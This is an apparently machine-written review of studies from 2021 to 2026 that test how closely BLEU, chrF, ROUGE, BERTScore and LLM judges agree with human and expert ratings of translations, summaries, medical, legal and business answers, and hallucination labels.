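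In a 2022 survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, Gehrmann and colleagues argued that neural systems had become so good that the surface features older metrics rely on often no longer distinguished one system from another.

Results were similar for summarization. In *SummEval* (2021), Fabbri and colleagues retested the metrics on newer systems and found none that correlated strongly with all four of the qualities that experts rated. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-ReSum* that people much preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of earlier models trained specifically for the task, although GPT-3's summaries had far lower ROUGE scores.

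### WMT in 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 translation metrics competition, the older metrics unexpectedly beat most of the learned ones. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) write in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that this result needs further analysis.

The organisers chose difficult source texts and longer, paragraph-like segments. They collected output from about 20 translation systems for each of 16 language pairs, 14 of which had references. For most pairs, raters marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect").

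The competition reports its results as correlations, but the two main measures are closer to accuracies. For systems it uses soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confidently the human scores and the metric's scores rank one system above another. If a statistical test of system A's lead over system B gives p = 0.02 on the human scores and p = 0.30 on the metric's scores, the metric gets 1 − |0.02 − 0.30| = 0.72 for that pair. An uninformative metric would average about 0.5.

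For segments, the measure is the share of pairs on which the metric and the rater agree. Each pair consists of two translations of the same source, and the rater may judge one better or score them equally. The organisers count small differences in a metric's scores as ties, with a cut-off tuned to each metric. The source-only baseline must give all translations of a segment the same score, so it agrees with the rater only on ties. Its result of 0.193 is therefore the share of pairs the rater tied. Ordering the translations at random without ties would get half of the remaining pairs right, so chance agreement is lower here, at about 0.40 of all pairs.

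The 2026 results in the table come from *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent technical report that reproduces part of that year's official results. They cover eight translation directions and use a new segment-level measure, a Pearson correlation between differences in human scores and differences in metric scores. The segment columns for the two years are therefore not comparable.

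| Metric | Kind | Systems, 2025 | Segments, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Segments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | lexical | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word pieces) | lexical | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| BLEU | lexical | 0.770 | 0.543 | – | – |
| BERTScore | embedding | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | learned | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | learned | 0.727 | 0.539 | – | – |
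| xCOMET-XXL | learned | – | – | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |

In 2025, chrF and BLEU did better than COMET-22 and MetricX-25 on both segments and systems. The margin on segments was tiny, with chrF agreeing with the raters on 1.5 percentage points more of the pairs than COMET-22 did. Lavie and colleagues found that the margin on systems was larger partly because some developers had tuned their translation systems to score well on learned metrics, which then gave those systems' output inflated scores. When the organisers left out the systems likely to have been tuned, COMET-22's soft pairwise accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU, while chrF's barely moved, at 0.786. This removed most of chrF's lead over COMET-22 but didn't restore the learned metrics' old advantage. Replacing soft pairwise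 accuracy with a plain count of correctly ordered pairs made almost no difference.

In 2025, Claude 4, used as an LLM judge, scored 0.833 on systems but only 0.352 on segments, which is below random ordering. A judge that ranks systems so well is unlikely to be worse than chance on their individual translations. It more likely gave many translations the same score, which counts against it on any pair where the rater saw a difference. In 2026, with the new measure and newer models, LLM judges led at both levels.

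The older metrics also depend heavily on the quality of the reference. In five of the 2025 language pairs, human raters ranked the reference above every machine translation. In three others (English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German), it ranked around the middle. The system-level scores of BLEU and chrF were about 0.15 lower in the second group than in the first, compared with a drop of 0.04 for COMET-22. This is a growing problem for similarity metrics, because when a machine translation is better than the reference, making it more like the reference makes it worse.

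BLEU and chrF also missed many complete failures. Some systems wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script, and raters gave such translations fewer than 10 points out of 100. For each metric, Lavie and colleagues chose the cut-off score that best separated these translations from the rest, and measured the result with F1. For English to Serbian, chrF reached 17 percent and BLEU 18 percent, compared with 42 percent for COMET-22, 73 percent for Claude 4 and 86 percent for a second human rater. For English to Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, chrF reached 36 percent, BLEU 39 percent and the second rater 78 percent. These estimates are generous because each cut-off was chosen and tested on the same data.

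A developer comparing two systems needs a fairly large gap in scores to predict that human raters will also see a difference. According to Lavie and colleagues, a lead of 0.87 BLEU points gives 80 percent confidence that the difference in BLEU is statistically significant, but the same confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference requires a lead of 3.0 points.

People also find these comparisons hard. *Hy-MT3* also describes a test in which ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English on a scale of 0 to 100. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Translation experts then revised and averaged the scores to make a gold standard. When comparing two translations, the typical annotator agreed with the gold standard about which was better in only 54.7 percent of pairs. Among translations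 this close in quality, even a very good metric would have a modest correlation with any single rater.

### Galen's Greek

WMT covers many languages and systems, but its raters aren't specialists in the subject of each text. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, asked specialists in ancient medicine and philosophy to judge English translations of Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. They took ten paragraph-length passages from each of two works. *On Mixtures* is an expository text with two published English translations, which served as references. *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds* is a collection of recipes that nobody had translated into English, so a member of the team wrote the references. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each translated all 20 passages, giving 60 translations.

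At least two experts examined each translation without knowing which model had produced it, marked its errors, and met to settle their disagreements. The score was

$$100 - 100 \times \frac{n_{\text{minor}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + 25\,n_{\text{critical}}}{\text{number of words}}$$

where each n is the number of errors of that severity. One critical error in a 215-word passage costs 11.6 points. The experts counted mistakes in terminology and content, including additions and omissions, and ignored style.

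| Metric | Pearson r, all 60 | Spearman rho, all 60 | Pearson r, *On Mixtures* | Pearson r, drug recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| COMET | 0.60 | 0.51 | −0.07 | 0.62 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| chrF++ | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| BLEU | 0.45 | 0.42 | −0.08 | 0.42 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| BLEURT | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

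BERTScore's correlation of 0.75 is one of the better item-level results for a similarity metric, but it comes entirely from the drug recipes, where the translations averaged 79.9 points with a standard deviation of 26.2. On *On Mixtures*, where the translations averaged 95.2 points and varied little, none of the seven metrics had a correlation distinguishable from zero.

Much of that spread comes from two passages full of rare names for minerals and plants. All three models translated them badly, and ChatGPT scored 0 on one, with 13 critical errors. These low scores inflate Pearson r. BERTScore's rank correlation (rho) on all 60 translations is only 0.43. Within the drug recipes, only BERTScore and COMET had significant rank correlations, at 0.71 and 0.65.

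Even those figures may partly reflect how hard each passage was. Zainaldin and colleagues calculated the share of words in each Greek passage that are rare or absent in a large collection of ancient Greek. Across the 20 passages, this share, which doesn't depend on the translations, correlated at −0.93 with the average expert score. With all 60 translations pooled, a metric could therefore do well just by tracking difficulty, like the one Brabant imagined. The published interval of 0.62 to 0.85 around BERTScore's 0.75 is probably also too narrow, because the three translations of each passage aren't independent.

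One of the raters had also written the references for the drug recipes. Where the Greek is ambiguous, that rater's interpretation may have influenced both the references and the ratings, which would raise the correlation for the recipes, where it was high.

Individual metric scores could be far too low or far too high. The experts gave ChatGPT's translation of one drug passage 95.7 points, but its BLEU score was 9.1 percent. Claude's translation of the same passage got 97.9 points from the experts and a BLEU score of 13.8 percent. COMET scores could be too high. The translation with 13 critical errors had a COMET score of 73.3 percent, only 4 points below the average for passages other than the two badly translated ones. The experts' average was 56.7 points lower on those two passages than on the others, while the COMET average was only 4.8 points lower.

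BLEU scores were not comparable between the two works either, averaging 33.3 percent for *On Mixtures* and 17.1 percent for the drug recipes. When Zainaldin and colleagues left out the three hardest drug passages, the experts' averages for the two works were within 2.1 points, but BLEU was still 47 percent lower for the recipes. BLEU had two references for *On Mixtures* and only one for the recipes, and the models may also have seen the published translations in training. The choice of reference affected scores even within a single work. Lexical metrics were higher against one of the published translations of *On Mixtures* in 67 to 73 percent of comparisons, while COMET was higher against the other in 77 percent.

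The metrics agree better with the experts when scores are averaged for each model. The experts ranked Gemini first, Claude second and ChatGPT third on both works, and the average chrF++ and METEOR scores gave the same order. This was true even for *On Mixtures*, where neither metric correlated with the ratings of individual translations. Three systems are too few to prove much, since a random ordering would match the experts' ranking one time in six for each work.

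### Summaries in five domains

In the broadest recent test on summaries, Nguyen and colleagues compared 14 metrics on seven datasets covering news, scientific papers, government reports, Reddit posts and patents. They report in the abstract that lexical metrics correlate weakly or negatively with human judgments. Many individual results look that way, but they need careful reading.

Nguyen and colleagues report Kendall tau for each metric without specifying whether it compares systems or single summaries, but the significance levels make this fairly clear. On SummEval, a tau of 0.32 is not significant, which is expected with 16 system averages but practically impossible with 1,600 summaries. The results for scientific papers (Arxiv) and government reports (GovReport) fit 12 systems each. The tau values for patents are spaced as they would be for five systems, although the dataset has six.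 The Reddit results (TLDR) must compare single summaries, because even a tau of 0.05 is highly significant there.

| Dataset and quality | Apparent level | BLEU | ROUGE-L | chrF | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, accuracy | 16 systems | −0.21 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| SummEval, coverage | 16 systems | −0.21 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| SummEval, coherence | 16 systems | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
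| Arxiv, accuracy | 12 systems | −0.61 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| GovReport, accuracy | 12 systems | 0.33 | −0.06 | 0.15 | −0.46 |
| GovReport, coverage | 12 systems | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.46 |
| TLDR, accuracy | single summaries | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| TLDR, coverage | single summaries | −0.12 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| TLDR, coherence | single summaries | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Patents, coverage | 5 systems | −0.74 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

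With so few systems, the estimates are very imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.24 to 0.76 for ROUGE-L's 0.55 on SummEval, and of −0.74 to −0.04 for BERTScore's −0.46 on the government reports. Nguyen and colleagues also tested several versions of some metrics, for a total of about 320 coefficients, not counting LLM judges. If none of the metrics had any relation to the ratings, about 16 of them would still be significant at the usual 5 percent level. High values can also arise easily. The Dale-Chall readability score, which depends only on sentence length and the number of unfamiliar words, had a tau of 0.60 with coverage on SummEval, higher than any of the similarity metrics.

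A more basic problem is that the metrics may not have compared the summaries with references at all. Nguyen and colleagues describe their task as reference-free evaluation, and their patent dataset has no reference summaries. They also attribute high ROUGE scores on patents to some models copying whole sentences from the document. ROUGE therefore presumably measured overlap with the source in that dataset, and may have done so in the others. Such overlap is largely a measure of copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, so a correlation with accuracy is unsurprising and provides little evidence about whether resemblance to a reference predicts quality.

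Comparing summaries with their source documents would make BLEU almost meaningless. Arxiv's source documents are about 28 times as long as the summaries, so the brevity penalty would be $e^{1-28}$, or roughly two trillionths. A summary 10 percent longer with the same n-gram precision would score about 13 times as much. BLEU would rank systems almost entirely by length, and the −0.61 for accuracy on Arxiv might only mean that longer summaries contained more errors. BERTScore uses networks that can usually process only a few hundred tokens at a time, so it may have compared each summary of a government report with just the opening of the report.

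The patent results have the same problem. ROUGE-1 had a tau of 0.80 with accuracy, but with five systems that isn't statistically significant (p = 0.083). Nguyen and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that word matching suits legal text, where changing a term can change the meaning. This is plausible, but BLEU, which also matches words, had a tau of −0.80 on the same data. If exact terminology were the explanation, the two metrics should not have ranked the systems in nearly opposite orders.

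The Reddit results are the most informative about single outputs because they rest on thousands of summaries. ROUGE-L, chrF and BERTScore correlated weakly with accuracy and coverage, with taus from 0.22 to 0.35, and almost not at all with coherence. However, the summaries are old. SummEval's systems predate GPT-3, and the newest model in the patent dataset is GPT-3.5. Word-overlap metrics did better on LLM-written hotel summaries in a study by Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, so the weak results for older systems may not apply to every use of newer ones.

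## How closely do they follow expert grades of single answers?

Answers to open questions are harder to grade with a similarity metric than translations are. Two doctors can give the same patient answers that differ in length and in the facts they include, and both be right, but a single reference contains only one of those answers.

Researchers have therefore asked people, usually specialists, to grade single answers, and checked whether the answers with higher grades also had higher BLEU, ROUGE or BERTScore values. The correlations are usually positive but weak. Most are between 0.1 and 0.4, and the highest for single answers is 0.48. None of the studies described here tested chrF.

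### Physicians who agreed with each other

In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) collected 25 questions that patients often ask about complex lymphatic anomalies, a group of four rare diseases. Seven language models answered each question. Three physicians who specialise in these diseases graded all 175 answers for accuracy from 1 to 5, without knowing which model wrote each one, and the team averaged the three grades.

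The study had no human-written reference answers, so Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4's, which had the highest average grade (4.77, against 3.53 for the next-best model). They tested the metrics on the other 150 answers. Spearman's rho with the physicians' grades was 0.24 for METEOR, 0.33 for ROUGE-L, 0.36 for BLEU and 0.41 for BERTScore. It was 0.76 for GPT-4 as a judge with the reference in its prompt. If scores and grades both follow bell curves, BERTScore would put two random answers in the same order as the physicians' grades about 64 percent of the time, and the GPT-4 judge would do so about 78 percent of the time.

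Neither disagreement among the physicians nor a narrow range of answer quality explains the weak scores. A single physician's grades had a reliability of 0.85, so the average of three has a reliability of about 0.95, and a perfect metric could reach a correlation of about 0.97 with that average. Even within one model's 25 answers, the grades had a standard deviation of at least 1 point on the five-point scale. METEOR did especially badly, considering that answer length alone had a rho of 0.17 with the grades.

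The choice of references limits what the comparison shows, because BLEU and BERTScore measured resemblance to GPT-4's selection of facts and wording. References written by physicians might have produced higher or lower correlations. The GPT-4 judge may also have had an advantage, because it was comparing other models' answers with its own. But without a reference, the judge's rho was still 0.66 or 0.69 (the paper gives both figures), well above BERTScore's 0.41.

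### Graders who disagreed, and grades that hardly varied

Executives agree with each other much less than these physicians did. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 professionals wrote 413 business problems based on cases from their own work. Six leading models answered them, and two evaluators from the relevant field graded each answer from 1 to 5 on command of the domain, fit with the local market, reasoning, communication, and how practical the plan was. Grading the six answers to one problem took about five hours.

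For 33 of the problems, the person who set the problem also wrote an ideal answer. These answers make unusually good references, because other experts who graded them blind alongside the models' answers preferred them to all six models' answers in 74 percent of rankings. Arnal and colleagues used 32 of them to calculate BLEU and ROUGE-Lsum, a version of ROUGE-L for texts of several sentences, for 192 model answers. Pearson r with the average grade was 0.27 for BLEU and 0.37 for ROUGE-Lsum, and Kendall tau was 0.21 and 0.29.

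The paper describes these figures as item-level averages. This probably means that the team correlated metric scores with expert grades across the six answers to each question, then averaged the correlations over the questions. If so, the figures don't reflect whether the metrics gave lower scores to answers on harder questions.

ROUGE-Lsum's raw correlation of 0.37 is close to ROUGE-L's 0.33 in the rare-disease study, but it may be a better result. Across the whole benchmark, two evaluators' grades for the same answer correlated at only 0.29. The average of two such grades has a reliability of 0.45, so the highest correlation a metric could be expected to reach is 0.67. ROUGE-Lsum reached about 55 percent of that ceiling, compared with 33 percent for ROUGE-L in the rare-disease study. This comparison is rough, since one study used Pearson's r and the other Spearman's rho, and evaluators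 may have disagreed more or less on the 32 questions than on the rest of the benchmark.

Neither metric ranked the six models in the same order as the experts. Both ranked the weakest model last, but each gave the same average score to the models that the experts ranked second, fourth and fifth.

In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) tested metrics on answers to questions about contracts, using references written by experts. Lawyers graded each answer's correctness on a five-point scale. One dataset came from the legal technology company Robin AI and had about 870 graded answers, judging by the published p-values. The other had 170, mostly from the public benchmark LegalBench.

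BERTScore's correlation with the correctness grades was 0.16 on the first dataset and 0.13 on the second. ROUGE-L's correlations were 0.13 and 0.17, and BLEU's were 0.09 and 0.16. The lawyers also graded relevance, which included whether anything important was missing, and no similarity metric's correlation with those grades reached 0.25 either. With 870 answers, the 95 percent interval around BERTScore's 0.16 runs from about 0.10 to 0.23. At a correlation of 0.16, BERTScore would put two answers in the right order about 55 percent of the time, which is slightly better than chance.

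However, the grades varied little, so there was little to predict. Enguehard and colleagues note that typically more than 90 percent of the answers were fully correct, and they had to add 20 wrong or partly wrong answers to the LegalBench set by hand. Before they did so, two lawyers gave the same correctness grade to 77 percent of the answers. Two people who each gave the top grade to a random 90 percent of answers would agree on at least 81 percent. Much of the small variation may therefore have been noise. Two off-the-shelf LLM judges working without references did no better than the similarity metrics, with correlations of 0.08 or less. LeMAJ itself, which has a model split each answer into claims and check them one by one, reached 0.26 on the first dataset and 0.70 on the second, where the added errors probably helped.

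### Do extra references help?

If one reference is too narrow, researchers can collect several. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) contains medical questions in English and Chinese, most with two or more answers by medical professionals. Some questions include photographs of a rash or a wound. The English dermatology test set has 100 questions with about nine references each, and the wound-care set has 93 with three each. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Chat answered all the questions in both sets. A third English set, LiveQA, reuses answers and grades from a 2017 competition, so its answers predate today's language models.

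Two dermatologists graded the English dermatology answers, and a surgeon and an emergency physician graded the English wound-care answers. They gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for overall quality, and could depart from the reference answers when they disagreed with them. One medically trained rater graded the Chinese answers on how consistent they were with the references. This is closer to what a similarity metric measures, so the correlations should be higher in Chinese.

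For dermatology, BERTScore and ROUGE-2 followed expert grades more closely in Chinese than in English. BERTScore's rho was 0.42 in Chinese and 0.37 in English, and ROUGE-2's was 0.41 in Chinese and 0.17 in English. For wound care, BERTScore's rho was lower in Chinese, at 0.12 compared with 0.22 in English.

Yim and colleagues varied the number of references only for the LLM judges. The table gives the average of the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations with the English grades.

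| Judge and subject | No reference | 1 reference | 2 references | 3 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, dermatology | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, dermatology | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, wound care | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, wound care | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The first reference helped in every case. The second and third helped steadily in wound care but not in dermatology, where the references often disagreed with each other. Three different diagnoses, all presented as correct, give a judge less guidance than a single diagnosis.

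The evidence on whether more references bring similarity metrics closer to expert grades is only indirect. When a question has several references, an output's BERTScore can be either its highest score against any reference or its average across them. The choice made almost no difference. Using the highest score gave a rho of 0.37 in English dermatology and 0.22 in English wound care, while averaging gave 0.39 and 0.20. The number of references also doesn't explain the differences between datasets. BERTScore's rho was 0.39 on MedDialog, a set of Chinese consultations with one reference per question, but only 0.12 on Chinese wound care, which has three.

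In another experiment, similarity scores followed expert grades poorly. Yim and colleagues scored each doctor's wound-care answer against the other two doctors' answers, and GPT-4o's answers against all three. Human experts gave the doctors' answers 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4o's 0.86, but BERTScore gave both 0.66, and ROUGE-L gave the doctors 0.44 and GPT-4o 0.45. In Chinese, the experts gave the doctors 0.98 and GPT-4o 0.66, while ROUGE-L gave the doctors 0.23 and GPT-4o 0.50. GPT-4o had one more reference to match, which probably raised its scores a little but is unlikely to account for the 0.27 difference in Chinese.

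Yim and colleagues also report how often each metric agreed with the raters on which of two systems better answered a question, counting ties as a third outcome. On LiveQA, BERTScore agreed with the raters 29 percent of the time and GPT-4o 65 percent, although BERTScore had the higher rank correlation.

The reason is probably the rule for ties, which counted any two BERTScores less than 0.05 apart as equal. In the rare-disease study, BERTScores had a standard deviation of only 0.01 to 0.02 within each model's answers. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, scored free-text legal answers from 15 models and found average BERTScores between 0.699 and 0.717, so all 15 averages would tie under this rule. A smaller threshold could have changed the result without changing the order of any two answers.

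### The coefficients and what the samples support

The table lists the correlations for single answers. The MORQA rows use a variant of BLEU designed for questions with many acceptable answers. For BERTScore and BLEURT, they use the higher of the possible values for each answer. The GPT-4o judge was given the references in every row that reports a correlation for it.

| Study | Subject | Answers (questions) | Coefficient | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Other | GPT-4o judge |
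|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Rare diseases | 150 (25) | rho | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.41 | METEOR 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Arnal and colleagues | Executive decisions | 192 (32) | r | 0.27 | 0.37 | – | – | – |
| Yim and colleagues | Dermatology, English | 300 (100) | rho | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.37 | BLEURT 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Yim and colleagues | Wound care, English | 279 (93) | rho | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.22 | BLEURT 0.27 | 0.38 |
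| Yim and colleagues | LiveQA, English | 233 (40) | rho | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.48 | BLEURT 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Yim and colleagues | Dermatology, Chinese | 300 (100) | rho | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.42 | BLEURT 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Yim and colleagues | Wound care, Chinese | 279 (93) | rho | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.12 | BLEURT 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Yim and colleagues | MedDialog, Chinese | 777 (259) | rho | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.39 | BLEURT 0.34 | 0.29 |
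| Enguehard and colleagues | Contracts, Robin AI | about 870 | r | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Enguehard and colleagues | Contracts, LegalBench | 170 | r | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.13 | – | – |

Many of the differences in this table are too small to distinguish from chance. Two metrics in one study score the same answers, so a test of whether one correlates better with expert grades has to account for how strongly the metrics correlate with each other. If they correlate with each other at 0.6 and with expert grades at around 0.3, their correlations with the grades have to differ by about 0.14 to be significantly different with 150 independent answers, and by about 0.10 with 300.

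Several models answered each question, so the answers aren't fully independent. In the worst case, the effective sample size is just the number of questions, and the difference has to be about 0.17 with 100 questions and 0.32 with 25. The actual requirement lies between these values and those for fully independent answers.

The rare-disease study's sample is too small to rank BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. BERTScore's lead over METEOR is significant if the 150 answers are treated as independent, but not if the sample size is taken to be the 25 questions. The GPT-4 judge's lead over BERTScore is significant either way. In EuroExec, ROUGE-Lsum's lead of 0.10 over BLEU is too small to rely on, and with the 32 questions as the sample size, even the correlation of 0.37 is barely distinguishable from zero.

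BERTScore's lead over ROUGE-L is better supported. It holds under the strict count on LiveQA and MedDialog, and it holds for English dermatology if the answers are independent. BERTScore was also ahead in eight of the nine rows with figures for both metrics, although some of those rows share questions.

The advantage of LLM judges is less consistent in MORQA than its abstract suggests. GPT-4o was far ahead of BERTScore for Chinese wound care (0.39 versus 0.12), and this difference holds under the strict count. For dermatology, the two were level in English and nearly level in Chinese, and on MedDialog BERTScore was ahead by 0.10. The rare-disease study, read alone, would make LLM judges look much better.

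### Short references and long answers

An answer's length can affect its metric score more than its correctness does. In *BALSAM*, Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues (2025) built a platform for testing language models in Arabic and at first ranked the models by ROUGE and BLEU. A small model, SILMA-9B, unexpectedly ranked first, ahead of much larger ones such as DeepSeek V3. When the team read samples of the output, they found that SILMA-9B tended to give terse answers. It answered one question with only the word "Paris", which was the reference answer, while other models wrote 25 words or more.

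If the reference answer is "Paris", a 25-word answer that contains the word once has a ROUGE-1 recall of 1 and a precision of 1/25, so its F1 is 0.08, while the one-word answer "Paris" scores 1.0. BLEU also depends on matching two-word runs, and a one-word reference has none. Exact matching is even harder in Arabic because the definite article is attached to the noun, so the words for "book" and "the book" don't match.

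Three people graded the correctness of 22 models' answers to 254 questions on a scale from 0 to 3. Al-Matham and colleagues correlated the average grades with the metric scores in each of 13 categories. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash extract the concise answer from each output and applied the metrics to those extracts.

| Category | BLEU | ROUGE-Lsum | ROUGE-Lsum, extracted | BERTScore | BERTScore, extracted |
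|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.48 | −0.63 | −0.39 |
| Entailment | 0.01 | −0.30 | 0.23 | −0.24 | −0.18 |
| Fill in the blank | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Information extraction | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Logic | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Program execution | −0.01 | −0.15 | 0.72 | −0.24 | −0.03 |
| Question answering | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
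| Reading comprehension | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Sequence tagging | 0.09 | 0.54 | −0.24 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Summarization | −0.19 | −0.39 | −0.75 | 0.09 | −0.60 |
| Text classification | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Text manipulation | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Translation | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

These figures probably aren't comparable with the ones for single answers. Al-Matham and colleagues don't specify whether they correlated single answers or the models' averages, but one result suggests they used averages. On logic questions, the three graders correlated with each other at only 0.60, so even a perfect metric should reach only about 0.90. An LLM judge reached 0.95. Chance could easily explain that excess with 22 averages, but hardly with 440 single answers.

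If the correlations are based on 22 averages, a value must be above roughly 0.42 or below −0.42 to differ significantly from zero. Only five of the 13 ROUGE-Lsum values before extraction are that far from zero, and one of those is negative. The differences between extreme categories, such as creative writing and sequence tagging, are still too large to be due to chance. A metric unrelated to story quality would have a correlation near zero, so −0.51 suggests that ROUGE-Lsum gave higher scores to stories with some trait the graders disliked, perhaps brevity.

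Extraction helped a lot when the reference was a short fact. In question answering, it raised ROUGE-Lsum from 0.34 to 0.81 and BERTScore from 0.41 to 0.85, though an LLM had already done the hard part by finding the answer in the output. Extraction hurt in summarization, where ROUGE-Lsum fell from −0.39 to −0.75, presumably because a summary has no single answer to extract.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same effect of length in *Developing foundations for biomedical knowledgebases from literature using large language models*. They used five models, each in two set-ups, to extract 11 kinds of information about predictors of response to cancer immunotherapy from nine publications, producing 990 answers. Two people graded the answers for accuracy and completeness against the team's own database entries, a method that should have favoured similarity metrics.

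Even so, Miao and colleagues found low consistency between the grades and all six metrics, including BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, which the other studies here did not test. BLEU and ROUGE tended to score correct but lengthy answers low and concise but incomplete ones high. For questions about the species tested, every reference was the single word "Human". ROUGE-2 was therefore 0 for every answer, right or wrong, and its correlation with the grades could not be calculated.

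### Agreement between averages

Some studies test whether a metric's scores are close to the experts' grades, rather than whether the two correlate. Balsamski, Kanclerz and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Versus Metric-Based Evaluation*, put 113 questions from prospective students at the Krakow University of Economics to five models, each in three configurations. Experts supplied a reference answer for every question. A panel of three (four, according to another passage in the paper) then graded, on a scale of 1 to 5, the 565 answers from one configuration of each model.

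The paper reports no correlations, only the results of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one set of scores is systematically higher than another. ROUGE-L, BERTScore and an LLM judge all differed significantly from the experts, though the LLM judge differed least. This test doesn't measure whether a metric ranks answers in the same order as the experts. A metric can differ significantly from the experts and still rank every answer correctly, if all its scores are too low by the same amount, and a metric that ranks answers at random can show no significant difference.

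For each model, Balsamski and colleagues also look for the metric whose average is closest to the experts' average. For DeepSeek, the closest was BERTScore, at 0.60, compared with 0.57 for the experts. The experts' figure is the total points divided by the maximum, so a model that got the lowest grade on every question would still have 0.20. ROUGE can go down to 0, while raw BERTScores seldom fall far below 0.6 in this study. The scales don't share a zero point, so a small difference between two averages is a coincidence.

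The ROUGE score for GPT-4o with university documents to consult is also hard to reconcile with the other results. This configuration answered "I don't know" to 62 of the 113 questions. The experts gave 64 of its answers a 1, although Brabant's scale would have given many such refusals a 3. Yet its average ROUGE score was 0.47, the highest of all 15 configurations. If the refusals had no overlap with the reference answers, the average could not have exceeded 0.45, even if the other 51 answers had matched their references word for word. The ROUGE averages may therefore come from a different set of answers than the experts' grades.

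## Do they detect hallucinations?

A metric that tracks overall grades poorly could still be good at identifying answers that contain something false. Researchers who build hallucination detectors often assume that similarity metrics are good at this. To avoid reading thousands of answers, they label an answer as a hallucination if its similarity to a reference falls below a cut-off. People who checked these labels found many errors, though there seem to be fewer when the answers are short.

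### Supported or true

A claim can be true without appearing in the source, as when a summary of a drug leaflet adds a correct warning about grapefruit. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination in two ways. Under *reference faithfulness*, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under *factual correctness*, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or gives a false specific, such as a wrong name or date.

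Suppose someone asks when *Pride and Prejudice* came out, and the reference is "1813".

| Answer | Hallucination under reference faithfulness? | Hallucination under factual correctness? |
|---|---|---|
| "1813" | No | No |
| "1813, by Jane Austen" | Yes | No |
| "1813, by Emily Brontë" | Yes | Yes |
| "1847" | Yes | Yes |

Measuring faithfulness to a reference makes sense when the reference is a full source document that the output is supposed to follow. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (Jing, Billa and Godbout, 2024), a study from the travel company Expedia, distinguishes *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which add something the source doesn't contain. If the reference is a single word, nearly every true detail in the output counts as an extrinsic hallucination.

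Even for summaries, checking only against the source can mislead. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues that this check penalizes human writers more than language models, because people more often add context on purpose, while models' additions are more often made up. Four methods that checked the summaries' claims against outside sources all rated the human summaries as more factual.

### Changed numbers and extra words

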